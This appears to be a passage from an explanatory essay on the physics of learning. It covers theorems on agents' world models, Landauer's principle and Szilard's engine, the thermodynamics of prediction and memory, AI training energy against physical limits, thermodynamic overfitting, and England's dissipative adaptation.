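For the button, with $\delta = 0.1$, this is about seven percentage points at depth 101 and 0.7 at depth 10,001. An agent that can achieve long sequences of goals must therefore have accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails. But it needn't know much about rare events, because an error of one percentage point, though small for the button, is ten times the probability of something that happens one time in a thousand.

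They also prove that nobody can recover information about these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. Such an agent can choose the best immediate action without revealing how likely that action is to work. In an experiment, they trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

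The theorem is less surprising than its title suggests, because the goals in the proof are nearly questions about probabilities. A robot that always makes the right choice about the button must in some sense know how often the button works. The theorem shows that someone could extract a model from the robot's choices, but not that the robot uses one to plan.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and environments they can't fully see. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate, but an agent can't use them to avoid learning about its environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires agents to perform well only on average, not on every goal. He also proves that some agents need memory. Suppose a bet on the left wins 90% of the time after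 one history, and a bet on the right wins 90% of the time after another. If the current observation is the same in both cases, an agent without memory wins only half its bets on average, 44% below the best possible rate. An agent that does better must have an internal state that distinguishes the two histories. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test.

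### An agent with one goal

Most agents don't accept arbitrary goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximises a single kind of reward. The environment has $n$ states, the agent sees the current state and chooses one of $m$ actions, and the reward depends on the state. They assume that all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely and prove that the optimal policy contains exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. This holds for any assignment of rewards that doesn't give every state the same amount.

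Suppose a building has ten rooms with four doors each, and each door leads to other rooms with unknown probabilities. A policy specifies one door for each room, so there are $4^{10}$ policies. Swapping the labels on two doors turns a building where one policy is best into a building where another is best. Harwood and colleagues repeat this argument to show that each policy is optimal in an equal share of all possible buildings. Ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible buildings to one part in $4^{10}$, which is 20 bits of information.

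A full description of the building needs 360 independent probabilities, so 20 bits is far from a complete model, at only about one-eighteenth of a bit per probability. The result applies only to an optimal policy that is deterministic and has no memory. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must contain.

### What physics would have to add

None of these theorems depends on a law of physics. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem holds for any rule that gives the probability of each final state, given the initial state and the action, so it would hold even if energy weren't conserved and distant objects influenced each other instantly. In 2004 Touchette and Lloyd wrote that their results "do not rely on thermodynamic principles, or even physical principles", although in 2000 they had called them the ultimate physical limits on control. Their first proof treated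 the controller and its surroundings as a closed system with constant entropy, but the extra variables they used to close the system didn't have to correspond to anything real.

Physics can still determine the numbers that go into the theorem, including $B$. If every available action is a reversible rule on exact states, the actions only rearrange those states, so $B$ is 0 and the controller needs one bit of information for each bit of entropy it removes. With friction and cold surroundings, $B$ can be large, which is why a ball can settle at the bottom of a bowl without a controller. To stop the ball at a known spot on a frictionless surface, someone would have to find out its position and velocity.

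Locality and noise can limit the mutual information between an optimiser and what it changes. In the game of telephone with coins, a controller that can flip the original left coin but see only the tenth copy can remove at most 0.008 bits of the left coin's entropy, however it uses what it sees. By the laws of thermodynamics, the information also requires energy.

Physical regularities can also reduce how much an agent has to find out for itself. Harwood and colleagues' result depends on the agent not knowing in advance what any action does. They show that $n \log_2 m$ bits is the maximum under any other assumptions about which environments are likely. If the laws of physics made the same door the best choice in four of the ten rooms in every possible building, the optimal policy would contain at most 12 bits about the particular building, instead of 20.

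## What energy must be spent to measure, remember and predict?

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives the amount of information a controller needs, but not the energy needed to handle it. Physicists have disagreed for almost a century about whether that energy is needed to acquire information or to erase it. The argument started with an imaginary engine that contains a single molecule.

### Szilard's engine

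Leo Szilard described the engine in 1929. One molecule bounces around a box and exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature $T$. Someone slides a partition into the middle and finds out which side the molecule is on. They then attach a small weight, so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition towards the empty side. The space available to the molecule grows from $V/2$ to $V$, and the work it does is

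$$\int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{k_BT}{v}\,dv = k_BT \ln 2.$$

At 300 K this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, enough to lift a bacterium by about 0.3 micrometres. Heat from the surroundings replaces the energy the molecule loses, so the engine turns heat into work. If nothing else had changed, the engine could repeat the cycle forever, which would break the second law of thermodynamics.

The owner has to know where the molecule is to tell which way the partition will move. Szilard concluded that measurement must produce enough entropy to cancel the gain. Dennis Gabor and Léon Brillouin later supported him with a calculation about light. The owner can see the molecule only with a photon that stands out from the box's thermal radiation, and such a photon has more energy than the engine yields.

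The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* describes a magnetic device that Charles Bennett proposed in 1982 to measure the molecule's position without light. Its memory starts at 0, stays at 0 if the molecule is on the left, and switches to 1 if it is on the right. The final state of memory and molecule determines their initial state, so the step is reversible and can produce arbitrarily little heat. But the memory then contains a random bit, and the next cycle needs a memory set to 0.

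### Landauer's principle

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that resetting the memory is the step that requires energy. A second one-molecule box can serve as the memory, with the molecule on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To reset it to 0, the owner removes the partition, puts it back at the far right and slowly pushes it to the middle. This takes at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of work, which ends up as heat and cancels the engine's gain.

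Destroying information doesn't use up energy by itself. The owner could remove the partition, wait, and put it back in the middle. This would destroy the old bit but leave the memory random instead of blank. Making an *unknown* bit blank does use up energy, whereas someone who knows that the bit is 1 can switch it to 0 with no minimum energy use. Computation doesn't have to use up energy either. An AND gate is irreversible, because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0, but Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps.

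Physicists have tested Landauer's principle with microscopic beads. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, used a laser to hold a glass bead in one of two wells, which stood for 0 and 1. The average heat released approached $k_BT\ln 2$ as they made the reset slower. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap*, found that a very slow reset takes $0.71 \pm 0.03\ k_BT$ of work, close to the theoretical minimum of $0.69\ k_BT$. These experiments show that a real device can get close to the limit, but they don't rule out a device that does better.

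### Is the principle circular?

John Earman and John Norton argued in 1999 that information can't explain why Szilard's engine fails. If we assume that the engine and its owner obey the second law, we can work out how much energy the owner's memory must dissipate, but the second law already rules out the engine without any appeal to information. Szilard and Landauer both argued in roughly this way, though they disagreed about which step must dissipate energy. The alternative is to treat Landauer's principle as a new law of nature, which would need independent support.

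The best reply is to derive the principle from mechanics. Barbara Piechocinska published such a proof in 2000, and a simplified version is short. Suppose a bit starts in state $i$ with probability $p_i$. Its surroundings start in an exact state with energy $E$, with probability $e^{-E/k_BT}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two evolve together under one reversible rule and end with the bit in state $f$, which has probability $p_f$, and the surroundings at energy $E'$. Consider the ratio

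$$R = \frac{p_f\, e^{-E'/k_BT}}{p_i\, e^{-E/k_BT}}.$$

To average $R$ over all starting states, we multiply each value by the probability of that start, which cancels the denominator. The rule never sends two starts to the same end, so what remains is a sum of $p_f e^{-E'/k_BT}/Z$ over different end states, which is at most 1. The average of $\ln R$ therefore can't be positive, and this gives

$$\langle Q \rangle \ge k_BT\,(H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}),$$

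where $\langle Q \rangle$ is the average heat released and $H$ is the entropy of the bit in nats. For a random bit that ends up blank, the right-hand side is $k_BT \ln 2$.

Norton and Orly Shenker object to proofs of this kind because a memory is either 0 or 1 and can't jump between them. In their view, a probability distribution over the two values has nothing to do with thermodynamic entropy. They may be right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Piechocinska never calls the distribution's entropy thermodynamic. Her proof assumes only thermal surroundings and a procedure that works the same way whichever value the bit has.

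Shenker and Meir Hemmo also point out that the reset needn't warm the surroundings if it can leave some other object, such as a shoe on the floor, in one of two places. The principle still holds if everything except the heat bath has to end up as it began. Armen Allahverdyan and Theo Nieuwenhuizen claim that it fails at very low temperatures, where a quantum system's interaction with its surroundings is no longer negligible.

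The argument needs reversible mechanics as a premise, but not the second law. Physicists have described an imaginary velocity-dependent force that violates Liouville's theorem and can compress a gas without a compensating change elsewhere. In a universe with such forces, the second law could be violated whatever was true about information. Landauer's principle is therefore a limit set by physics, unlike the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which would hold in that universe too.

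### The cost of nostalgia

A memory that follows a changing world can waste energy even if nobody resets it. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) considers a system with state $s$ and a signal $x$ that affects its energy, $E(s,x)$. The system might be a molecule in a cell, and the signal the concentration of a chemical. At each step, the signal changes while the system's state stays fixed, which does work on the system. The system then relaxes and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

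Some of the work is recoverable in principle, because it raises the system's thermodynamic free energy. Away from equilibrium, and averaged over signals, this is

$$F = \langle E(s,x) \rangle - k_BT\,H(s \mid x),$$

where $H(s \mid x)$ is the uncertainty about the system once the signal is known. The dissipated work is the work done minus the rise in $F$. When the signal changes from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$, the average energy rises by exactly the work done, so these cancel and only the entropies remain:

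$$\langle W_{\text{diss}} \rangle = k_BT\,\big[H(s_t \mid x_{t+1}) - H(s_t \mid x_t)\big] = k_BT\,\big[I(s_t; x_t) - I(s_t; x_{t+1})\big].$$

The first mutual information measures how much the system remembers about the current signal, and the second measures how much its state helps predict the next signal. Still and colleagues call the difference "nostalgia".

For example, suppose a molecule and its signal each have two states, and the molecule has less energy when they match. If the energy difference is $2.2\,k_BT$, the molecule settles into a match nine times in ten. We can calculate how much energy it wastes at 300 K, assuming it settles fully between changes in the signal.

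| Chance that the signal flips | Memory (bits) | Prediction (bits) | Lost when the signal changes ($10^{-21}$ J) | Total lost per step ($10^{-21}$ J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0 | 1.52 | 3.64 |

The last column is larger because the molecule also wastes energy as it relaxes, so nostalgia is only a lower bound on the total energy wasted. Nostalgia also raises Landauer's limit, because a device must release heat for both the information it erases and its nostalgia.

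Still and colleagues conclude that any system with a memory must predict its environment to be as efficient as possible. The condition about memory matters because a molecule that doesn't respond to the signal has no nostalgia either, so efficiency alone gives no reason to start remembering. They suggest that evolution may favour efficient prediction, and note that some molecular machines come close to 100% efficiency, but their efficiency doesn't show that those machines evolved to predict.

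Better prediction can increase waste. In *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) modelled a channel in a cell membrane that opens when several molecules bind to it. Making the channel depend on more molecules at once improved its predictions but also increased its power consumption. Much of that power went to inefficient prediction, but they add that nostalgia is not guaranteed to be a close estimate of the total waste in general. *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018) found that nostalgia's share of the waste depends on how fast the system responds relative to changes in its environment. In its two-state models, that share is at least 91% when the system is ten times faster than its environment, but is only guaranteed to be at least 9% when the system is ten times slower.

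The theorem also assumes that the system doesn't influence the signal, so it covers a thermometer but not a thermostat, which changes the temperature it measures. It counts only predictions of the next step. Suppose a signal repeats every two steps but successive values are independent. A memory of the current value then predicts the value two steps later perfectly, but the formula counts that memory as waste because it doesn't help predict the next value.

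### What a neuron pays to learn

The molecule follows fixed rules, whereas a learner changes its own parameters. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, model a neuron that has to learn whether to fire in response to each of several input patterns. Its weights, the strengths of its connections, jitter with thermal noise while a learning rule pushes them towards useful values. If $\sigma_T$ is the correct response to a pattern and $\sigma$ is the neuron's response, then

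$$\sum_{\text{patterns}} I(\sigma_T; \sigma) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{weights}} \left(\Delta S + \frac{\Delta Q}{k_BT}\right),$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in a weight's entropy in nats and $\Delta Q$ is the heat it releases. A neuron can therefore acquire at most one nat of information, or 1.44 bits, for each unit $k_B$ of entropy that its weights produce.

Learning slowly saves energy. By the paper's formulas, a neuron with one weight, one pattern and a learning force of 3 in the paper's units learns about 0.64 bits, whether suddenly or gradually. Sudden learning releases $4.5\,k_BT$ of heat and is about 9% efficient. If the force builds up over 100 times the weight's relaxation time, the heat falls to $0.09\,k_BT$ and the efficiency rises to about 57%. With many weights and patterns, this kind of learning, called Hebbian learning, never reaches 100% efficiency, partly because it makes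 poor use of the examples.

In that model the correct responses are random, so the neuron can only memorise them. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) models a neuron that learns a rule from examples and applies it to new inputs. If the neuron has very many weights, its information about the correct answer to a new input is at most the entropy that *each* weight produces. A neuron that is right 90% of the time has 0.53 bits (0.37 nats) of this information, so with 1,000 weights it must produce at least about $370\,k_B$ of entropy in total, which corresponds to about $1.5 \times 10^{-18}$ joules at 300 K.

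Both results cover any learning rule of the assumed form, including one that releases heat and learns nothing. The 2016 result also does not cover learning with feedback, which most practical methods use.

### Why records are about the past

So far, we have assumed that a memory exists. Learners depend on records, and records are of the past, even though the microscopic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* points out that weather forecasts need precise global measurements and a lot of computation, and still fail after about a week, while almost anyone can make a weather record that lasts for millennia.

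*Memory and entropy* (Rovelli, 2020) explains the difference between remembering and predicting with a room in which heavy balls fly among hanging pendulums. The pendulums are nearly still, but now and then a ball hits one and makes it swing until friction stops it. If you see a pendulum swinging widely, you can infer that a ball has hit it, but not that one is about to. For the reverse to happen, a ball would have to arrive at just the right moment to absorb nearly all the pendulum's motion, which is possible but extremely unlikely.

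Three conditions are enough to produce such traces: the balls start with more energy than the pendulums, the two rarely interact, and the pendulums lose their motion slowly. The initial difference in energy is a form of low entropy. Without it, collisions would be as likely to stop a pendulum as to start one. Rovelli argues that the information in traces can't exceed the entropy produced in making them. This limit is loose, since the heat from a footstep produces far more bits of entropy than are needed to describe the footprint.

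The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer argue that records depend on the state of the early universe. A footprint is informative only if the sand was smooth beforehand, which they call the sand's "ready state". Confirming that the sand was smooth seems to require an earlier record, which needs its own ready state, and so on. They end the regress by assuming that the early universe had very low entropy (the *Past Hypothesis*), which they say makes it likely that recording devices were in their ready states.

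Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, find a gap in Albert and Loewer's account. Its examples, such as a half-melted block of ice, are systems whose entropy is rising. But people also have good records of last month's weather, whose entropy isn't rising overall because the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat.

Wolpert and Kipper focus instead on how a memory reaches its ready state, before it records anything. Waves smooth a beach whatever it looked like before, which raises the total entropy of beach and waves. Wiping a flash drive is similar. The ready state can also be disordered. If stones on a cave floor spell "Help!", we infer that someone moved them, because stones that fall from a roof normally land at random. A computer's memory can work differently. Someone who knows the program and the current contents can sometimes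 work out both earlier and later contents, as a forecaster does with the weather.

This explanation is plausible for beaches, but it isn't quite a proof. By Landauer's principle, a slow enough reset moves entropy from the memory to its surroundings without changing the total, so preparing a memory doesn't have to raise total entropy. Wolpert and Kipper acknowledge that they haven't proved that records need the second law. Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, argue that even a perfectly reversible memory would record only the past. A useful memory has to work without being fine-tuned to match what it will record, and they argue that running one backwards would require such fine-tuning. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) holds that the second law alone is not enough to explain the direction of memory.

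*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) applies the same reasoning to agents. An agent's sensors need lower entropy than the unknown states they measure, its memory has to start in a known state, and its learning system needs free energy. Such agents can therefore arise only in a universe out of equilibrium. This condition is necessary for learning, but many places that meet it, such as the surface of the Sun, don't seem to contain any learners.

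### Can the second law vouch for its own evidence?

People believe the second law because of records of past experiments, which looks circular if records themselves depend on the second law. *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) examines this problem. Suppose we know only that the universe's entropy is low now. Because the microscopic laws are symmetric in time, entropy will probably be higher in the future and was probably higher in the past too. Our memories would then probably be the result of a chance fluctuation, not of the events they seem to record. Physicists call a mind in this position a "Boltzmann brain".

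A common reply is that this argument undermines itself, because our evidence for the laws of physics comes from the same memories. Wolpert and colleagues accept that the argument is circular, but point out that a circular argument can have a true conclusion. They also describe a version that avoids the problem, in which the universe's entropy reached its minimum in the year 1000. Records of experiments since then would be reliable, but apparent records of earlier events could be accidents.

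They conclude that we can't use physics to decide between these possibilities. The Past Hypothesis assumes that entropy was low at the Big Bang, and the Boltzmann brain argument assumes that it is low today. Anyone who trusts the evidence for both assumptions should use both. For some values of the parameters, entropy would then have risen over most of history but fallen very recently, which contradicts the usual second law. So trusting records requires a prior assumption, as Hume would have expected. The second law can still help explain how records carry information about the past, even if nobody can use it to prove that they do.

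### How far AI training is from the limits

Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025) reports that training the Maverick version took 2.38 million hours of processor time on chips that draw up to 700 watts. That is up to $6 \times 10^{12}$ joules, excluding cooling. Resetting Maverick's 400 billion parameters once at 300 K, with 16 bits per parameter, would take at least $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ joules, so training used up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ times as much energy.

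That comparison is a little unfair, because training overwrites the same memory many times. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token (roughly a word) and trained on about 22 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, this took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. If each operation erased 32 bits, the minimum energy would be about 200,000 joules, roughly enough to bring half a litre of water to the boil. Training still used about 30 million times as much. Reversible computing could in principle lower the minimum.

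Because the gap is so large, these limits can't be used to predict which networks will learn, or how much a network will learn from a given amount of electricity. They are more informative about cells, where a molecule of the fuel ATP releases only about $20\,k_BT$, roughly 30 times the minimum energy for resetting a bit. A theory of learning built on energy limits could therefore help explain molecular sensors, but for now it would explain very little about AI.

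## Can physical driving or work extraction produce learning by itself?

Energy limits constrain learners that already exist. A more ambitious idea is that thermodynamics also helps to bring learners about. One version is that a device extracts the most work from its surroundings if it models them. Another is that matter gradually takes on forms that suit an outside force that keeps pushing it.

### Work as a score for models

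Boyd and colleagues study devices that turn any regularity in a stream of symbols into work. Each symbol is a physical object with two states of equal energy, such as a molecule on the left or right of a box. Suppose the symbols are coin tosses, and a designer expects heads with probability $q$. The device first raises the energy of the heads state to $-k_BT\ln q$ and the energy of the tails state to $-k_BT\ln(1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.7, this step takes $0.36\,k_BT$ of work when the symbol is heads and $1.20\,k_BT$ when it is tails. The device then slowly lowers both energies to zero while the symbol exchanges heat with its surroundings, which yields $k_BT\ln 2$, or about $0.69\,k_BT$. So the device gains about $0.34\,k_BT$ on heads and loses $0.51\,k_BT$ on tails.

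For a sequence of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $N$, the work is

$$W = k_BT\,\big[\ln P(\text{data}) + L \ln N\big],$$

where $P(\text{data})$ is the probability that the device's model gives to the sequence. Its logarithm is the *log-likelihood*, which machine learning algorithms often maximise when they fit a model to data. The other term is the same for every model, so the device that extracts the most work from a sequence is also the one whose model makes that sequence most probable. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, the results in units of $k_BT$ are as follows.

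| Model's probability of heads | Work on heads | Work on tails | Average per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | −0.51 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | −1.61 | −0.07 |

The overconfident device does worse than one that treats the coin as fair. It falls short of the best device by $k_BT$ times the KL divergence between the true distribution and its model, which is 0.15 nats here. The same arithmetic applies to a gambler who bets 90% of their money on heads and 10% on tails at even odds. The bet multiplies their money by 1.8 on heads and 0.2 on tails, and the natural logarithms of those factors are 0.59 and −1.61.

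A device needs memory to exploit patterns over time. In the sequence 010101..., each symbol looks random by itself, so a device without memory can't extract any work. A device that remembers the last symbol can predict the next one and extract up to $k_BT\ln 2$ of work from it. Boyd and colleagues show that a device that wastes no work must remember everything about the past that helps to predict the future. The design of an efficient device and its model of the input can therefore be derived from each other.

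But the result covers only devices that are already as efficient as their models allow. Most objects, such as rocks, extract no work from a stream of symbols. The device in the example also doesn't learn, since its $q$ never changes. The learning happens when someone gives copies of the same data to many devices and keeps the one that has stored the most work. Boyd and colleagues call this selection "thermodynamic learning", but they don't describe a physical process that would carry it out.

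The copies are also a problem if the process is meant to supply its own energy. Copying a symbol requires a blank memory, which could itself yield $k_BT\ln 2$ of work, and no device can get more than that from the copy. So a population of devices can't gain net energy from copied training data, although the winner may later gain some from new data. Boyd and colleagues leave the winner's later performance for future work and leave open how far driven physical systems naturally tend to maximise work.

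### Engines that overfit

A device that extracts the most work from old data can fail on new data. Suppose the first three tosses of the 70% coin are all heads, which happens about a third of the time. The device that extracts the most work will be one that assigns heads a probability of 1, because it extracts the full $k_BT\ln 2$ from each toss. But this assignment gives the tails state infinite energy, so in theory the first tails requires an infinite amount of work.

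Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024), in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, found this failure in simulated engines with one, two or three memory states. They trained the engines on up to 100 symbols from a source that takes five memory states to predict perfectly. More memory never reduced the work an engine extracted in training. With fewer than about 20 symbols, the best engines often extracted the maximum of $k_BT\ln 2$ per symbol. Sustaining that on new data would have violated the second law of thermodynamics. On new symbols, three-state engines trained on up to about 50 symbols had infinite losses, usually because some combination of memory state and symbol had not occurred in training and the engine treated it as impossible. With about 100 training symbols, the three-state engine came close to perfect efficiency.

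The researchers then added two energy penalties that a real engine might incur. The first is the energy needed to set up the engine's predictions, which is higher for more extreme probabilities. With this penalty at the strength they chose, the best estimate after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, known as Laplace's rule of succession. Three heads in a row then give an estimate of 0.8 instead of 1, and the device gains about $0.05\,k_BT$ per toss in future. The second is the energy an engine may waste if it starts in the wrong memory state, until it is synchronised with its input. This penalises engines whose predictions differ greatly between memory states without enough data to support the differences.

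Boyd and colleagues tested these costs on 200 random strings at each of several lengths. The engines with both costs did worst in training and best on new data. They could also use three memory states without the infinite losses. A third state still didn't help with simpler sources that need only two. So physical costs can discourage needless complexity, much like the penalties engineers add to machine learning.

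The paper concludes that "nature conspires to bring about predictive machines", but this goes beyond its evidence. The researchers chose the strength of the set-up cost. Their program also checked every permitted way of connecting up to three memory states and picked the best, a search that quickly becomes impossible as memory grows. The paper accepts that physical processes in general are "by no means guaranteed" to maximise work.

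### Dissipative adaptation

The biophysicist Jeremy England has proposed that groups of atoms can, under certain conditions, restructure themselves to burn more and more energy, without anyone selecting the best arrangement. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) describes this process, which England calls *dissipative adaptation*.

It starts from a theorem about reversibility. If a system in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$ follows some path and releases heat $Q$, that path is $e^{Q/k_BT}$ times as probable as its exact reverse. For a path that releases $10\,k_BT$, this is a factor of about 22,000. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, use the theorem to compare two possible futures, $B$ and $C$, of a system that starts in state $A$:

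$$\ln\frac{P(A\to B)}{P(A\to C)} = \ln\frac{\Omega_B}{\Omega_C} + \ln\frac{P(B\to A)}{P(C\to A)} + (\Psi_B - \Psi_C) - (\Phi_B - \Phi_C).$$

Here $\Omega$ is the number of exact states that look like each outcome, and $P(B\to A)$ is the probability of returning if the driving force runs backwards. $\Psi$ is the average heat released during the transition, in units of $k_BT$, and $\Phi$ is a correction for how much that heat varies. If two outcomes are equally disordered and equally easy to return from, the system is more likely to reach the one whose history reliably released more heat. A driven system can release extra heat only by absorbing work, and some arrangements absorb more than others. Similarly, a child on a swing gains height only from pushes at the right rhythm. Perunov and colleagues therefore expect driven matter to pass through arrangements tuned to the force acting on it.

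They illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three states in a row, with equal barriers on both sides. Without a driving force, it is equally likely to hop left or right. They then make the left-hand barrier and the left-hand state rise and fall together, so that hopping back from the left is always equally hard. If the barriers average $10\,k_BT$, the particle hops left about 27 times as often as right, and a typical leftward hop releases about $5\,k_BT$ of heat.

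The condition about returning is essential, because releasing heat makes a path more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different path. Suppose a particle can cross a barrier of $20\,k_BT$ into a deep well and release $10\,k_BT$ of heat, or cross a barrier of $5\,k_BT$ into a shallow well and release $1\,k_BT$. It will cross the low barrier about three million times as often, although that route releases less heat. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" for this reason. Predicting where a system will go also requires knowing its barriers, and someone who knew those could simulate the system instead.

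### Simulations and experiments

Whether matter adapts in this way therefore has to be checked case by case. In *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, Horowitz and England (2017) simulated randomly connected chemical reactions in an environment where only rare combinations of concentrations could draw strongly on the energy supply. Over long periods, the networks tended towards states finely tuned to extremes of that supply. Kachman, Owen and England also reported elevated work absorption in a simulated toy chemistry. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found that the best-adapted state of a simple quantum system was the one the system had absorbed the most work to reach.

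Other systems don't favour dissipation so clearly. In *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026), simulated self-propelled particles dissipated a lot of energy when forming stripes and little when forming clusters of three. Without intervention, they formed both structures. To get one structure reliably, the researchers used an algorithm that periodically gave more weight to simulations with high or low power, so the selection again came from outside the system.

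In the result that looks most like learning, a system absorbs *less* work over time. Gold and England (2019), in *Self-organized novelty detection in driven spin glasses*, simulated a *spin glass*, a disordered magnet made of many spins that each point up or down and interact with a few others chosen at random. Every 100 seconds of simulated time, the program applied a magnetic field picked at random from a small fixed set, and each field pushed every spin up or down with its own strength.

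At first the changing fields flipped many spins and did a lot of work on the magnet. Over the next 300 changes of field, both the flipping and the work declined. When Gold and England switched to a new set of fields, the flipping returned to its original rate and then declined again. When they brought back the first set, the flipping rose less than it had with the new set, so the magnet had kept some trace of its earlier exposure. Simply heating a similar magnet also reduced its flipping, but by less, even though its internal energy fell further. Settling into a state of low energy therefore cannot fully explain the decline in the driven magnet's flipping.

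A likely reason is that arrangements the fields disturb a lot soon change into others, while those they disturb little tend to stay. Sand on a vibrating metal plate behaves similarly, bouncing away from the parts that move and collecting along the lines that stay still. In the spin glass, many spins became slow and stable, while a few kept flipping without disturbing the rest.

This is hard to reconcile with the popular version of England's idea, in which matter dissipates more and more energy. England's formula allows it, because the formula concerns the heat released while the system is reaching a state, not after it gets there. But if a driven system can adapt by absorbing either more work or less, the theory predicts little until someone specifies the system in detail.

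### How much does the magnet learn?

In *Machine learning outperforms thermodynamics in measuring how well a many-body system learns*, Zhong, Gold and colleagues (2021) measured how much information a similar magnet of 256 spins contained about the fields. In each trial, they exposed the magnet to one of five sets of four fields, and they ran 1,000 trials for each set. They then trained an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and uses them to approximately reconstruct the input. Its input included only the directions of the spins, not the fields that had produced them.

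The researchers could use the compressed numbers to identify the set of fields in nearly 100% of new trials. When they used the work the magnet was absorbing instead, they could identify it in only about 25%, compared with 20% for guessing. The arrangement of the spins therefore contained much more information about the past than the absorbed work did.

The autoencoder was used to measure what the magnet had learned, and it didn't compete with the magnet at the same task. If anything, its high score is evidence that the magnet had recorded a lot. Boyd and colleagues' 2020 paper describes this result as machine learning outperforming physical evolution, but that seems to be a misreading.

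Zhong and colleagues also wanted to exclude trivial records, such as a thumbprint in putty, which disappears as soon as someone smooths it. They report that the magnet's changes were lasting and involved more than a few loose spins. They add that suspensions, polymer networks and rafts of soap bubbles can also keep a record of patterns in the forces applied to them. But constant driving is not enough by itself, because the magnet learns well only in a narrow range of conditions. If it is too hot, the spins wander and keep no record, and if it is too cold, they can't rearrange themselves.

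The magnet learns in the modest sense that it changes in response to its surroundings, and the same surroundings then disturb it less. Gold and England go further and describe its state as embodying accurate predictions. These predictions amount to little more than that the same fields will recur, because the program chose each field at random from the set, so the sequence had no pattern to learn.

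### From dissipation to prediction

England's process favours histories that release a lot of heat, whereas the argument from nostalgia explains prediction in systems with a memory only if they need to waste little energy. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*, tries to reconcile the two. He starts from structures such as flames and convection cells, which help run down an energy source but need some of its energy to maintain themselves. Once such a structure exists, another can feed on it, and so on, as life on Earth feeds on sunlight. He argues that each new level has less energy available but does not necessarily need less to maintain itself.

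Suppose maintaining a structure takes 10 units of energy per second. A structure that receives 100 units per second can survive with an efficiency of 10%. If the supply halves at each level, structures three levels up receive 12.5 units and need an efficiency of 80%. According to Ueltzhöffer, the second law still favours them, because total dissipation is greater with them than without them. If their energy supply varies over time, they may have to predict the variation to be efficient enough.

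Ueltzhöffer, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks*, examined part of this argument in a simulation. Their chemical network had three self-sustaining states that took the same work to maintain but differed in efficiency. As they lowered the fuel concentration, the least efficient state collapsed first and the most efficient last.

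The simulation supports the claim that scarcity can eliminate inefficient structures, but the researchers built in the differences in efficiency and reduced the fuel by hand. The fuel was constant during each run, so there was nothing to predict, and the step from efficiency to prediction is still untested. The researchers also point out that food webs are an exception to the supposed decline in energy from level to level, because plants concentrate the energy of sunlight and animals concentrate it further.

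### Is something else doing the selecting?

Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?* distinguishes two meanings of "adaptation": gradual change through natural selection, and a direct physical response to new conditions. The spin glass adapts only in the second way. Its stable arrangements outlast its unstable ones, which is a kind of selection, but no arrangement copies itself. Perunov and colleagues stress that their argument doesn't rely on reproduction, and admit that it is "quite a mystery" how driven matter would learn to absorb energy better without it.

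Evolution can do more because it builds on earlier successes. *Darwinian properties and their trade-offs in autocatalytic RNA reaction networks* (Ameta, Arsène and colleagues, 2021) says that evolution requires variation, differences in reproduction, and heredity. *Evolution before genes* argues that a chemical network can accumulate adaptations only if it is enclosed in compartments and has several stable states, some of which selection can favour. Driving a mixture of chemicals doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. England accepts this, saying in BBC Science Focus' *The origin of life* that something could harvest energy very well without being able to replicate, and that all known life comes from countless generations of competition.

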